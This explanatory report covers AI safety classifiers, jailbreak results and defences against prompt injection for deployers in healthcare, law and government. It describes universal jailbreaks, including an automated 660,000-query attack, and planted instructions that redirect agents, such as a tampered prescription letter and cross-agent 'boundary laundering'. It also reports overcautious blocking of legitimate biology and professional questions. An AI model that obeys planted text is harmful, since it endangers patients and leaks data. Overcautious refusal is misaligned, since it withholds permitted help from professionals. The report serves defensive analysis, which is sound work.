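From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, about 5,500 of every 100,000 queries would get a second check and 50 would get a refusal. These proportions also explain most of the saving in compute. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the average falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, which is the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of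 the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### How much better the new system is

The table gives results for all four systems, with costs relative to the previous-generation pair of classifiers. The costs, refusal rates and counts come from Cunningham and colleagues. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the counts.

| System | Relative cost | Production refusal rate | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) |
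|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

The reduction in compute is large and credible, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, using the 2025 study for the 0.38%. The last-generation system's rate in the table is 0.073%, so the drop from that system is about a third. The production system refuses more than the two systems before it.

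The ranking by vulnerability rate is based on very few vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and finding one is compatible with an expected number from 0.03 to 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 0.1 to 28.1 per million, a range that includes the last-generation system's estimate of 18.7. The average rate over all the queries, 12.4 per million, lies inside all four intervals.

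Two systems' true rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison of the first and last systems is useful. If their true rates were equal, the older system would still have 13 or more of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time, because it received more queries. The evidence for exchange classification in general is a little stronger. The three newer systems all use it, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 4.5% of the time, though grouping the systems after seeing the results weakens this evidence.

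The uncertainty is wider than these calculations show. Participants sent the production system about 114 queries an hour, so many were presumably small variations on one idea rather than independent attempts. The systems also guarded different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The better guidance and larger reward probably made those systems easier to break, but the new questions could have made them easier or harder.

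Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the fastest successful attack on the production system took 30 hours, the longest such time among the four systems. But only one attack on it succeeded, and the fastest of 13 successful attacks would tend to be quicker than a single one even if each were just as hard to find.

### Attacks from outside the bounty programme

No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. One version of the paper's abstract describes the same system as production-grade. A clean bounty result is therefore limited evidence that a system can withstand the best attackers. This also applies to the newer system, whose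 clean result came from the same kind of programme.

Government testers have had similar success. Anthropic reports that British and American government red-teamers developed a universal jailbreak that got past its detection methods, which led the company to rethink the design instead of fixing a single flaw. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks of both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. Against Anthropic's system, the attack raised the average score on harmful questions it had not been tuned on from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with extra prompting. The institute compares this result with the system's record of over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, which suggests that the institute attacked the first generation and not the January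 design.

The attack took months to develop, but running it took about 660,000 queries and cost around $330. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because an attacker can keep learning from repeated attempts if a classifier checks each exchange separately. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

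The latest independent test is more favourable. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on leading models in July 2026. They ran the test for FAR.AI, a research organisation that had earlier red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful goals in one of five domains, such as biological threats or cyberattacks. They found no universal combinations for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the 1,000 combinations chosen at random, they found 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Grok 4.5, and they found many more for both models among the 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

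Results differed sharply between models, and Timm and colleagues suggest that the two strongest owe theirs to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. But the test measured whole products, so it doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed and how much the safety training did. It also excluded attacks that learn from the target's replies. Even for fixed attacks, finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with about 0.3% of all possible combinations working. There were more than 100 million to draw from, so about 300,000 could still work.

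Neither of these tests shows how well the January design would withstand an outside attacker who adapted to it. According to Computer Weekly, UK AISI found some way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes. Classifiers seem to have made attacks slower and harder, which helps when most attackers give up early.

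### What carries over to hospitals, law firms and ministries

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a trained classifier can usually recognise them from the text. But the text may not show whether a drug dose is safe. Ten milligrams may be right for one patient and dangerous for another whose kidneys are failing, and the conversation may never mention kidneys. Likewise, a contract summary can look complete without the liability cap, and so can a summary of a public consultation that omits one objection. To catch these errors, a classifier would need the patient's record, the contract or the original consultation responses.

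An exchange classifier could receive those documents as part of the conversation. It would then have to check facts, which none of Anthropic's tests measured, and it would process anything an attacker had planted in the documents. Planted material is a real danger because the government testers found that a false claim of human review could get content past Anthropic's early classifiers, though Anthropic has since fixed that fault. The claim in the contract tests that the lawyers had already settled a point is very similar.

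A hospital would also measure success differently. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But a single answer can harm a patient, so a hospital would also want to know about attacks that got answers to five questions or fewer, which the table above leaves out.

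A hospital should also expect a false refusal rate above 0.05%, because that figure comes from general traffic, most of which never mentions toxins, overdoses or infections. In the 2025 study, false refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, and the newer system relies on a probe that is more prone to flag harmless science. A hospital can learn its own rate only by running the classifier on its own messages, preferably without letting it block any at first.

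The basic design transfers to healthcare, law and public policy better than the figures do. Any deployer can judge an answer together with its question and reserve the more compute-intensive check for suspicious cases. Live scoring could let GOV.UK Chat display answers as the model writes them, but it is riskier for medical advice. Half a recipe for a weapon may be of little use, whereas "you can safely double the dose" is worse than no answer if the classifier stops the text before "unless you are pregnant".

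When a hospital or law firm uses a provider's model, the provider's classifiers may already screen its conversations, but only for the harms the provider chose. Anthropic, for example, publishes a list of which cybersecurity harms Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. A deployer should ask for the equivalent list for its own field and assume that the classifiers don't screen for anything missing from it.

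### Classifiers a deployer can configure itself

The quickest option is to give a general-purpose model the sector's rules and ask it to judge each exchange. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this role with an instruction alone, an instruction to reason first, and an instruction with 32 examples. Their trained classifiers stopped more attacks than any of the three, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. However, Anthropic was testing its own classifiers, on weapons questions, against a model it has long since replaced. Newer models can do well without special training, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on contracts.

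A prompted classifier suits a deployer that has written rules but few examples of attacks. A hospital could add a rule about a newly withdrawn drug in minutes. The main drawback is the cost of running a large model on every exchange, which a cascade can reduce, as the pairing of Haiku and Opus did for contracts. The rules should list what the assistant may discuss as well as what it may not. For a hospital, the permitted list would have to include overdoses, poisons and suicidal thoughts, or the classifier would block answers to the patients who most need them.

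Ready-made detectors take even less work because the deployer only has to set a threshold, but those Heimann and colleagues tested did badly on contracts.

Fine-tuning a small classifier takes more preparation than prompting a large one but costs less per message. The 2025 method gets around the shortage of real attacks by using a model to generate training examples from written rules. In Anthropic's experiments, accuracy generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of transforming the examples. In medicine, labelling would be the hard part, because a model that writes thousands of "safe" and "unsafe" doses will get some of them wrong, and the classifier will learn the mistakes. Pharmacists would have to check at least a large sample.

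A probe would take the least compute to run, but the deployer would need access to the model's activations, so it would have to host an open model itself or persuade its provider to run the probe. It would also have to train a new probe whenever it changed models, because a probe's weights fit only one model's activations.

The deployer has to set the threshold on its own traffic, whichever classifier it chooses, and needs many messages to confirm a low error rate. A hospital would need about 3,000 legitimate messages with no refusals to show with 95% confidence that its false refusal rate is below 0.1%. It would also need to test attacks separately, because a threshold that never blocks anyone would pass this check.

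Timm and colleagues recommend that filters take the conversation's history into account. A deployer can also screen an account's conversations together, since it knows which account sent each message. If a hospital limits each patient to 100 messages a day, one account would need 18 years to send the 660,000 queries that UK AISI's attack used. This limit protects a classifier that only the hospital runs. If the hospital relies on its provider's classifier, an attacker can develop the jailbreak through other accounts with that provider, then send the finished version to the hospital in a single message.

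## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Even a good classifier misses some attacks, so an application also needs limits that hold after an attack has fooled the model. Suppose a GP's AI assistant can read letters, draft prescriptions and send them to pharmacists. A rheumatologist writes to ask the GP to start a patient on methotrexate, 10 mg once a week. The GP tells the assistant to draft the prescription requested in the letter and send it to the patient's usual pharmacy.

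An attacker who tampers with the letter could add hidden text telling the assistant to email the patient's record to a stranger or send the order to a different pharmacy. The attacker could also change "once a week" to "once a day", which can make an ordinary dose of methotrexate fatal. Limits on the assistant's actions work well against the first two attacks but hardly at all against the changed dose.

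In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted material, that material should not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can reliably guarantee this, so they recommend narrower designs that cannot perform some tasks.

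### Marking untrusted text

The lightest measure is for the application to wrap the letter in markers, or encode it, and tell the model that everything inside is information, not instructions. The model's output is not restricted, and all its tools remain available. Marking guarantees nothing, because it relies on the same model that might obey the planted text to respect the markers. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that adapted to each, and they count marking among the less effective ones.

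Marking untrusted text takes away little of an application's usefulness, though, as long as nothing else depends on the marking. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when tested under attack, completed 66% of users' tasks if the application marked untrusted text, 61% with no defence, and 32% if a detector screened for injections. All these scores probably understate usefulness, because some of the planted text overwrote content that the task needed, such as the bill the user wanted to pay.

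### Separating the reader from the actor

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a stronger arrangement called the dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model with no tools reads the letter, while a privileged model uses the tools without ever seeing the letter.

What passes between the quarantined model and the privileged model matters most. In the strictest version, ordinary software accepts only a completed form from the quarantined model, with a drug from an approved list, a number of milligrams and a frequency from a menu. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar form for a diagnosis chatbot, because a summary of symptoms without free text cannot contain an instruction. In a looser version, the quarantined model can write free text, but the software stores it under a label such as ORDER. The privileged model handles only the label, and the software replaces the label with the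 text when it calls the tool.

Either way, the letter's words never reach the model that can act. The form can still be wrong, because "once a day" is a valid menu entry. The form also omits anything it has no box for, so if the rheumatologist wrote "start only if this week's liver tests are normal", the assistant might drop the condition. A practice that processes many letters should give each one a fresh copy of the quarantined model, so that a tampered letter can corrupt only its own form.

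### Fixing the actions before reading

The assistant can also write its plan from the GP's request alone, before it opens the letter: read the letter, extract the order, look up the pharmacy, send the order. Hidden text in the letter then cannot add a step that emails the record, but it can still change the content of the planned steps. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an assistant is asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss. A tampered calendar entry can change what that email says, but cannot make the assistant send another one.

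This design makes the assistant less flexible. If a genuine letter asks for a blood test first, the plan has no step for one, so the assistant has to go back to the GP.

The protection also depends on how the user words the request. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside content. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 88% of cases when the user left the choice of action to a document, compared with 64% and 43% for two groups of more specific requests. The GP in the example named the action but left the drug and dose to the letter, while a request such as "Deal with this letter" would leave the action open too.

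Three designs that restrict actions, including Ma and colleagues' own, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. For open-ended requests, two of them did this partly by allowing only tools that read information. An assistant limited this way could summarise the letter but could not prescribe anything until the GP said what to do.

### Restricting data and tools

Under the principle of least privilege, the prescribing assistant would get only what this task requires: one patient's record, the address of that patient's pharmacy, and a tool that sends orders. It does not need email. Goh and colleagues recommend a gate between the model and its tools, where software checks each proposed call against a list of permitted actions and either passes it unchanged or refuses it. If the list is right, this limit holds however thoroughly the letter has deceived the model.

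The list is hard to get right because permissions that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that may only find and move files. An attacker could still use it to move confidential files to a public drive. Similarly, planted text could make the assistant copy part of the record into a "note to the pharmacist" box, even in characters that don't show on the screen. Removing the box would prevent this, but then the GP could not explain an unusual order.

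Progent limits an agent's tool calls to those needed for the user's request. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it reduced the agent's usefulness by at most 7 percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the adaptive attacker's success rate from 52.4% to 7.7%.

### How CaMeL combines these limits

CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich published in 2025, combines separation, a fixed plan and restrictions on data. Its privileged model sees the GP's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the prescription, a simplified version would be:

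```
letter   = read_letter(patient)
order    = quarantined_model("extract drug, dose, frequency", letter)
pharmacy = look_up_pharmacy(patient)
send_prescription(pharmacy, order)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It calls the tools, passes the letter to the quarantined model and stores the results. The privileged model never receives the contents of `letter` or `order`.

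The interpreter also attaches two tags to every value, one recording its sources and the other recording who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The order is tagged as coming from an outside letter, and the pharmacy's address as coming from the practice's own records. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the tags and allows or denies the call. One policy might require that the address never come from a letter, and another might require that the recipient have permission to read everything in the message.

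Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give the guarantee a precise form. Let u be the user's request, e the trusted descriptions of the tools, and d everything the assistant reads later. The plan is

P = f(u, e),

and the actions the assistant takes are P(d). An attacker may choose d but cannot change P, so the plan fixes every possible sequence of tool calls before the assistant opens the letter. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. If the plan says to use the hospital pharmacy for urgent orders and the usual one otherwise, a tampered letter can choose between the two but cannot introduce a third. A system is fully secure in CaMeL's sense if it also enforces the policies on every tool call.

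### What the guarantee costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for this kind of attack, has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of them. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 without any attacks, it completed 49, or 51%. At least 22 of the failures came from plans that did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In at least 17 more, the policies blocked the plan, which a stronger model would not necessarily fix.

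Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on 112 multi-step professional tasks that a main agent shared among specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to handle results it cannot access, so developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance. These tests used no data policies, and a hospital's own policies would presumably block more tasks.

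The benefit also depends on the model. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate per attempt from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so a hospital that added CaMeL to it would lose usefulness for no measurable gain in security on this benchmark. The remaining argument for CaMeL is that it could stop attacks the benchmark doesn't contain. This is reasonable because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues note, large-scale adaptive red-teaming has had some success against every frontier model tested.

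### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee covers only one agent. Suppose the GP's assistant hands the order to a separate pharmacy agent by writing "Send this order:" followed by the extracted text. The pharmacy agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so planted text that was only data for the first agent becomes an instruction to the second. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it with three agents running GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but text planted in the database made the last agent also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

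Their fix gives each message between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. No attack succeeded against this version, which scored an average of 3.2 points lower on usefulness than ordinary CaMeL. Ilia Shumailov is an author of both CaMeL and this critique. In practice, the pharmacy may buy its software from another company, and the separation would work only if both systems supported it.

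CaMeL's policies also look at one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this makes it awkward to express rules about the whole task, such as "a doctor must approve before the assistant sends a prescription" or "every new methotrexate prescription must lead to a blood test". Their extension checks the plan against such rules before it runs. The approval rule would be

AG(send_prescription ⇒ approved),

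where AG means "at every point on every possible path". If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the model rewrites the plan. The extension caught all seven unsafe plans in a test on a security team's workflow, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The test was meant to go beyond CaMeL's policies, so this says little about how common such plans are. A practice could enforce the approval rule more simply by making the sending tool refuse any order without a doctor's approval. The blood test is harder, because no single tool call breaks that rule.

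CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is honest, so it defends against prompt injection but not jailbreaks. A user who wants a dangerous prescription can ask for one, and the plan will include it. Tallam and Miller, who work at the security company SentinelAI, add that an honest user may paste in text from an attacker. They also object that CaMeL does not inspect its final output, so a planted sentence could survive in a summary and mislead the GP. Information can also leak indirectly, for example if the number of times a program repeats a step depends on something confidential. Using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

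None of these limits stops the tampered dose. The assistant takes "once a day" from the letter the GP asked it to use, the dose fits the form, and the order goes to the right pharmacy. A strict policy could reject any order that depends on an outside letter, and Tallam and Miller describe this as CaMeL's default, but the assistant could then never fill a genuine request that relies on one. Limits on actions help even less when the assistant only produces text, since it can leave a clause out of a contract summary without taking any forbidden action.

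### Checking the content against an outside source

To catch the wrong dose, the application has to compare the order with a source the attacker cannot alter, such as a medicines database, which would list methotrexate for arthritis as a weekly drug. The check takes the draft order and returns either the same order or a warning. It guarantees only that an order that passes breaks none of the database's rules. The practice has to keep those rules current and deal with false alarms on unusual but correct prescriptions.

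Many checks sold as output verification are weaker than that name suggests. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes Guardrails AI, which checks whether an answer has the required structure and prompts the model again if it doesn't. "Methotrexate, 10 mg, once a day" would pass that check. The paper also describes TruLens, which can measure how closely an answer matches its source documents. That helps when the model invents a dose, but here the letter itself is false and the order matches it exactly.

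Letting the model choose what to look up also weakens the check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine by displaying passages from its official leaflet. Every word it shows is authentic, but a manipulated model could leave out the contraindications. The software should therefore retrieve the dosing limits and contraindications itself for every order, regardless of what the model selects.

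Even a perfect database would miss a change from 10 mg to 15 mg a week, since both are ordinary doses. Only the rheumatologist knows which dose they intended. For a high-risk drug, the practice could confirm the order with the rheumatologist's clinic, using a phone number from its own directory rather than the one on the letter.

### When approval protects and when it is only a signature

The last measure is to hold the order until a person approves or rejects it. How much protection this gives depends on the person, and reviewing orders takes their time and attention.

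Automation bias makes reviewers accept too many suggestions, and alert fatigue makes them stop reading warnings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. They cite research showing that people may not read privacy notices in apps once they find them annoying, and evidence that experts often ignore useful advice from algorithms while laypeople rely on it too much. A doctor might therefore dismiss a correct dose warning, and a patient might accept the wrong dose because the assistant suggested it. Neither line of research concerned prescriptions drafted by language models, so the findings support the general worry better than any estimate of its size.

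Reviewers' attention fades when almost every warning is false. Suppose one order in 10,000 has been tampered with and the database raises false alarms on 5% of genuine orders. Reviewers would see about 500 false warnings for every real attack. A GP who handles 40 orders a day would see, on average, one tampered order every 250 working days, and approving the others would almost always be the right decision.

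Asking for approval less often should help. Tallam and Miller propose letting the assistant read low-risk material freely, asking for a quick confirmation when untrusted data would change something in the user's own files, and requiring multi-factor approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Reading the letter would need no approval, saving a draft might need a click, and sending the order would need multi-factor approval. They did not test this scheme, and multi-factor approval can confirm who approved the order but not whether they read it.

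The information shown to the reviewer probably matters more than how often approval is required. A GP who sees only the assistant's summary adds little beyond a signature. Comparing the order with the letter would reveal any change the assistant had made to the order, but not the tampered dose, which is the same in both. To catch that, the GP has to know that arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly, or the screen has to show the normal dose from the database next to the order. Such medical knowledge probably explains why the physicians in Hauke and colleagues' experiment caught suspicious drugs far more often than missing diagnoses.

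The pharmacist is a second reviewer with separate training and dispensing records, and may well catch a daily dose. That protection weakens if the GP and the pharmacist each check less carefully because they rely on the other.

The approval must also apply to the exact order that the pharmacist receives. Goh and colleagues propose a workflow that puts a content filter after the clinician's approval. If that filter can rewrite the order as well as block it, the pharmacist may receive an order that the clinician did not approve. The approval screen should also reveal or remove invisible characters, since even a vigilant user can miss information hidden that way, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note.

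A practice can check whether its GPs read the orders they approve by occasionally inserting a test order with a known error, such as daily methotrexate. If a GP approves the test order, the software should stop it before it reaches the pharmacy. If GPs approve most of the test orders, the practice should treat their approval as a record of who is responsible and rely on the database and the pharmacist to catch a wrong dose.

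## False refusals and access for professionals

Asking a GP to approve each prescription takes a little time, but refusing a question can leave a professional without the answer. Professionals may need to ask questions that a stranger could ask to plan a crime. A hospital toxicologist might ask how much of a heart drug is lethal and how soon symptoms appear, because a patient has just swallowed a bottle of it. A defence lawyer might ask how a type of invoice fraud works, to test the prosecution's account of what her client did. An election official might ask how someone could mislead voters about where to vote, so that his staff can prepare.

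The toxicologist can phone a poison centre, but the patient gets sicker while she waits. The lawyer can find the answer in books, but this takes hours that her client may not be able to pay for. The official needs advice before polling day because it is useless afterwards.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It intends to block "prohibited" requests, such as help with ransomware, no matter who asks, even though defenders regularly use some of the techniques in that category. "High-risk dual use" includes the security testing discussed earlier, where the user's authority matters. "Low-risk dual use" covers work that mostly helps defenders, and "benign use" covers routine tasks like fixing known bugs.

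### The safety margin

No threshold separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, because a well-disguised harmful request can get a lower harm score than a clumsily worded harmless one. Claude Fable 5 therefore has a wide safety margin, which blocks many requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked.

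The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, the attacker probably gains something harmless. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in this group, though that is the company's own judgement. The margin is a weaker buffer against a dangerous request convincingly disguised as homework, because such a request can cross the whole margin at once.

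Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This is a reasonable defence of the launch, but biologists bore most of the burden while people in other fields got most of the benefit.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a filter checks one million messages, 10 of which are attacks. It flags 500 messages, including 9 of the attacks. This is a good filter, since it stops 90% of attacks and blocks only 491 of the 999,990 legitimate messages, or 0.05%. Even so, only 1.8% of the messages it flags are attacks.

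In general, the share of flags that are attacks is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of messages that are attacks (the base rate), s is the share of attacks the filter catches, and f is the false refusal rate. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate and the threshold. The middle row is the filter just described, and the other two use invented but plausible figures.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Legitimate messages blocked per million | Flags that are attacks, at 10 attacks per million | Flags that are attacks, at 1,000 per million |
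|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 44 | 12% | 93% |
| Middle | 90% | 491 | 1.8% | 65% |
| Strict | 100% | 4,990 | 0.2% | 17% |

At 10 attacks per million, moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches one more attack and blocks about 4,500 more legitimate messages. That may be worth it if the attack could help someone build a weapon, but hardly if it would only produce an embarrassing screenshot. A single flag is also poor grounds for suspending an account, because at the middle threshold and the lower base rate in the table, 98% of the suspended users would be innocent.

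An average rate also doesn't show who gets refused. If toxicologists send 1,000 of the million messages and receive half of the 491 false refusals, the filter blocks about a quarter of their messages. Everyone else has a false refusal rate of about 0.025%, so a provider that looks only at the overall rate of 0.05% would see no problem.

### Measured refusals

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. That average included programmers and novelists as well as biologists, but the model almost always passed biologists' questions to a weaker model.

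Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology blocks in August 2026, but the figure came from its own testing, and it did not publish the rate before or after. If the classifier had been blocking nearly every biology question and people kept asking the same ones, roughly 15% would still have gone to the weaker model. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the same 85% to benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, so professionals may have gained much less. The August changes mainly helped with tasks such as interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the toxicologist's question might well have gone there too.

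Before restoring access to Fable 5 after its June suspension, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the earlier safeguards had. With Fable 5.1 in September, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

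The independently measured refusal rates on medical questions given earlier range from under 1% for four models to over 99% for Fable 5 on one benchmark. The gap probably comes more from Anthropic's worries about Fable 5's biology capabilities than from difficulty in classifying medical questions.

There is much less evidence on legal and political questions. MyCity failed to answer 23 of 48 questions. If those questions were a random sample, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of about 33% to 63%, but some of the failures may have had nothing to do with safeguards. America.gov retreated from political questions, but we can't estimate a rate from that.

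A law firm can get a more useful estimate of the false refusal rate by testing the assistant on its own staff's questions, including the unpleasant ones that criminal lawyers routinely ask. If the assistant refuses none of 300, the rate is probably below 1%.

### Letting the user's role change the answer

Verifying a user's role helps even if professionals are no more honest than anyone else. Suppose that 10 in a million users are attackers, and that attackers ask about lethal doses 1,000 times as often as members of the public. A person who asks about lethal doses then has about a 1% chance of being an attacker. But if toxicologists ask about lethal doses as often as attackers do, the question is no evidence of bad intent among verified toxicologists, and the chance stays at 10 in a million.

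Providers have started to base access on this principle. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted. Its programme for life scientists relaxes only the biology safeguards, so a verified biologist gets no extra help with malware. Anthropic says its programme for security professionals now has three levels of access instead of one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends both programmes to a newer model.

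Other arrangements verify an institution and leave it to manage its own staff. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic grants permissions to an organisation, whose administrators assign them to specific workspaces. If a provider offered workspace permissions for clinical toxicology, a hospital could give its poisons unit looser settings and keep strict settings on its patient chatbot.

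### Computing a trust score

Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, propose a guardrail that continually recalculates how far to trust each user. The score is

T = η·AT + (1 − η)·DT.

AT measures the user's credentials, as confirmed by outside bodies such as a university that verifies an email address. It also depends on how closely the question matches the user's verified field. DT measures conduct, and η sets how much weight the credentials get. Conduct is scored as

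DT = (a + cw + 1) / (a + bn + 2),

where a and b count the user's safe and unsafe messages, with older ones counting less. The term c measures how similar the latest message is to earlier ones, w is its weight, and n makes an unsafe message count for more than a safe one. Take w = 1 and n = 5 for illustration. A user with eight safe messages and a similarity of 0.8 scores 9.8/10 = 0.98. One unsafe message would lower that to 9.8/15, or about 0.65.

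The guardrail answers a sensitive question only if the score T reaches a threshold, and higher scores unlock more detailed reference material. In a demonstration with chemists asking about explosives, a score of 0.8 unlocked less critical information and 0.95 unlocked the most dangerous. A chemistry degree is not a good reason to release the most dangerous information. For topics with catastrophic potential, Hu and colleagues suggest also requiring a human expert's authorisation.

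In the main test, only the trust-based guardrail allowed most questions in a user's own field while blocking most questions outside it. It gave highly trusted users access on 97.53% of questions in their field and 0.83% outside it. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, allowed 96.30% of questions in the field and 89.94% outside it, and its third version allowed 4.32% and 3.63%.

But the users were invented profiles, and the questions were apparently all harmful, since most of the published percentages fit 162 questions inside the user's field and 358 outside it, which add up to the 520 harmful prompts in the dataset. The test therefore shows that the guardrail can sort questions by subject, but not that it can distinguish a professional's legitimate question from a dangerous one, because the guardrail allowed nearly every harmful prompt in the field that the user's credential covered.

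### Forged credentials and stolen accounts

The formula is also weak against theft of a well-credentialled account. When a top-ranked body has verified a user, η is 1, so conduct does not affect the score. If only one body vouches for the user, AT is that body's rating multiplied by the match between the question and the user's field. A thief who asked dangerous questions in the right field would therefore keep the owner's score. A separate rule sets η to 0 after poor conduct, but Hu and colleagues do not explain which rule takes precedence when both apply. They also recheck credentials after every ten high-risk interactions, but this would expose the thief only if the check required something the thief had not stolen.

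Anthropic requires a government ID and a live selfie for some features, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, likens Anthropic's verification of security researchers to the identity checks banks make before opening an account. Such checks make forgery harder, but they don't stop a colleague from using a session that a verified toxicologist left open. A hospital should link the looser settings to its staff directory, so that access ends when somebody leaves. It should also ask for a second proof of identity before a session uses those settings.

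Identity is also weak evidence of purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the project to a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request and the company banned the accounts, but the operator returned with new identities. The scientists may well have had genuine degrees and jobs, in which case a check of their qualifications would have found nothing wrong.

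### Privacy and people without an institution

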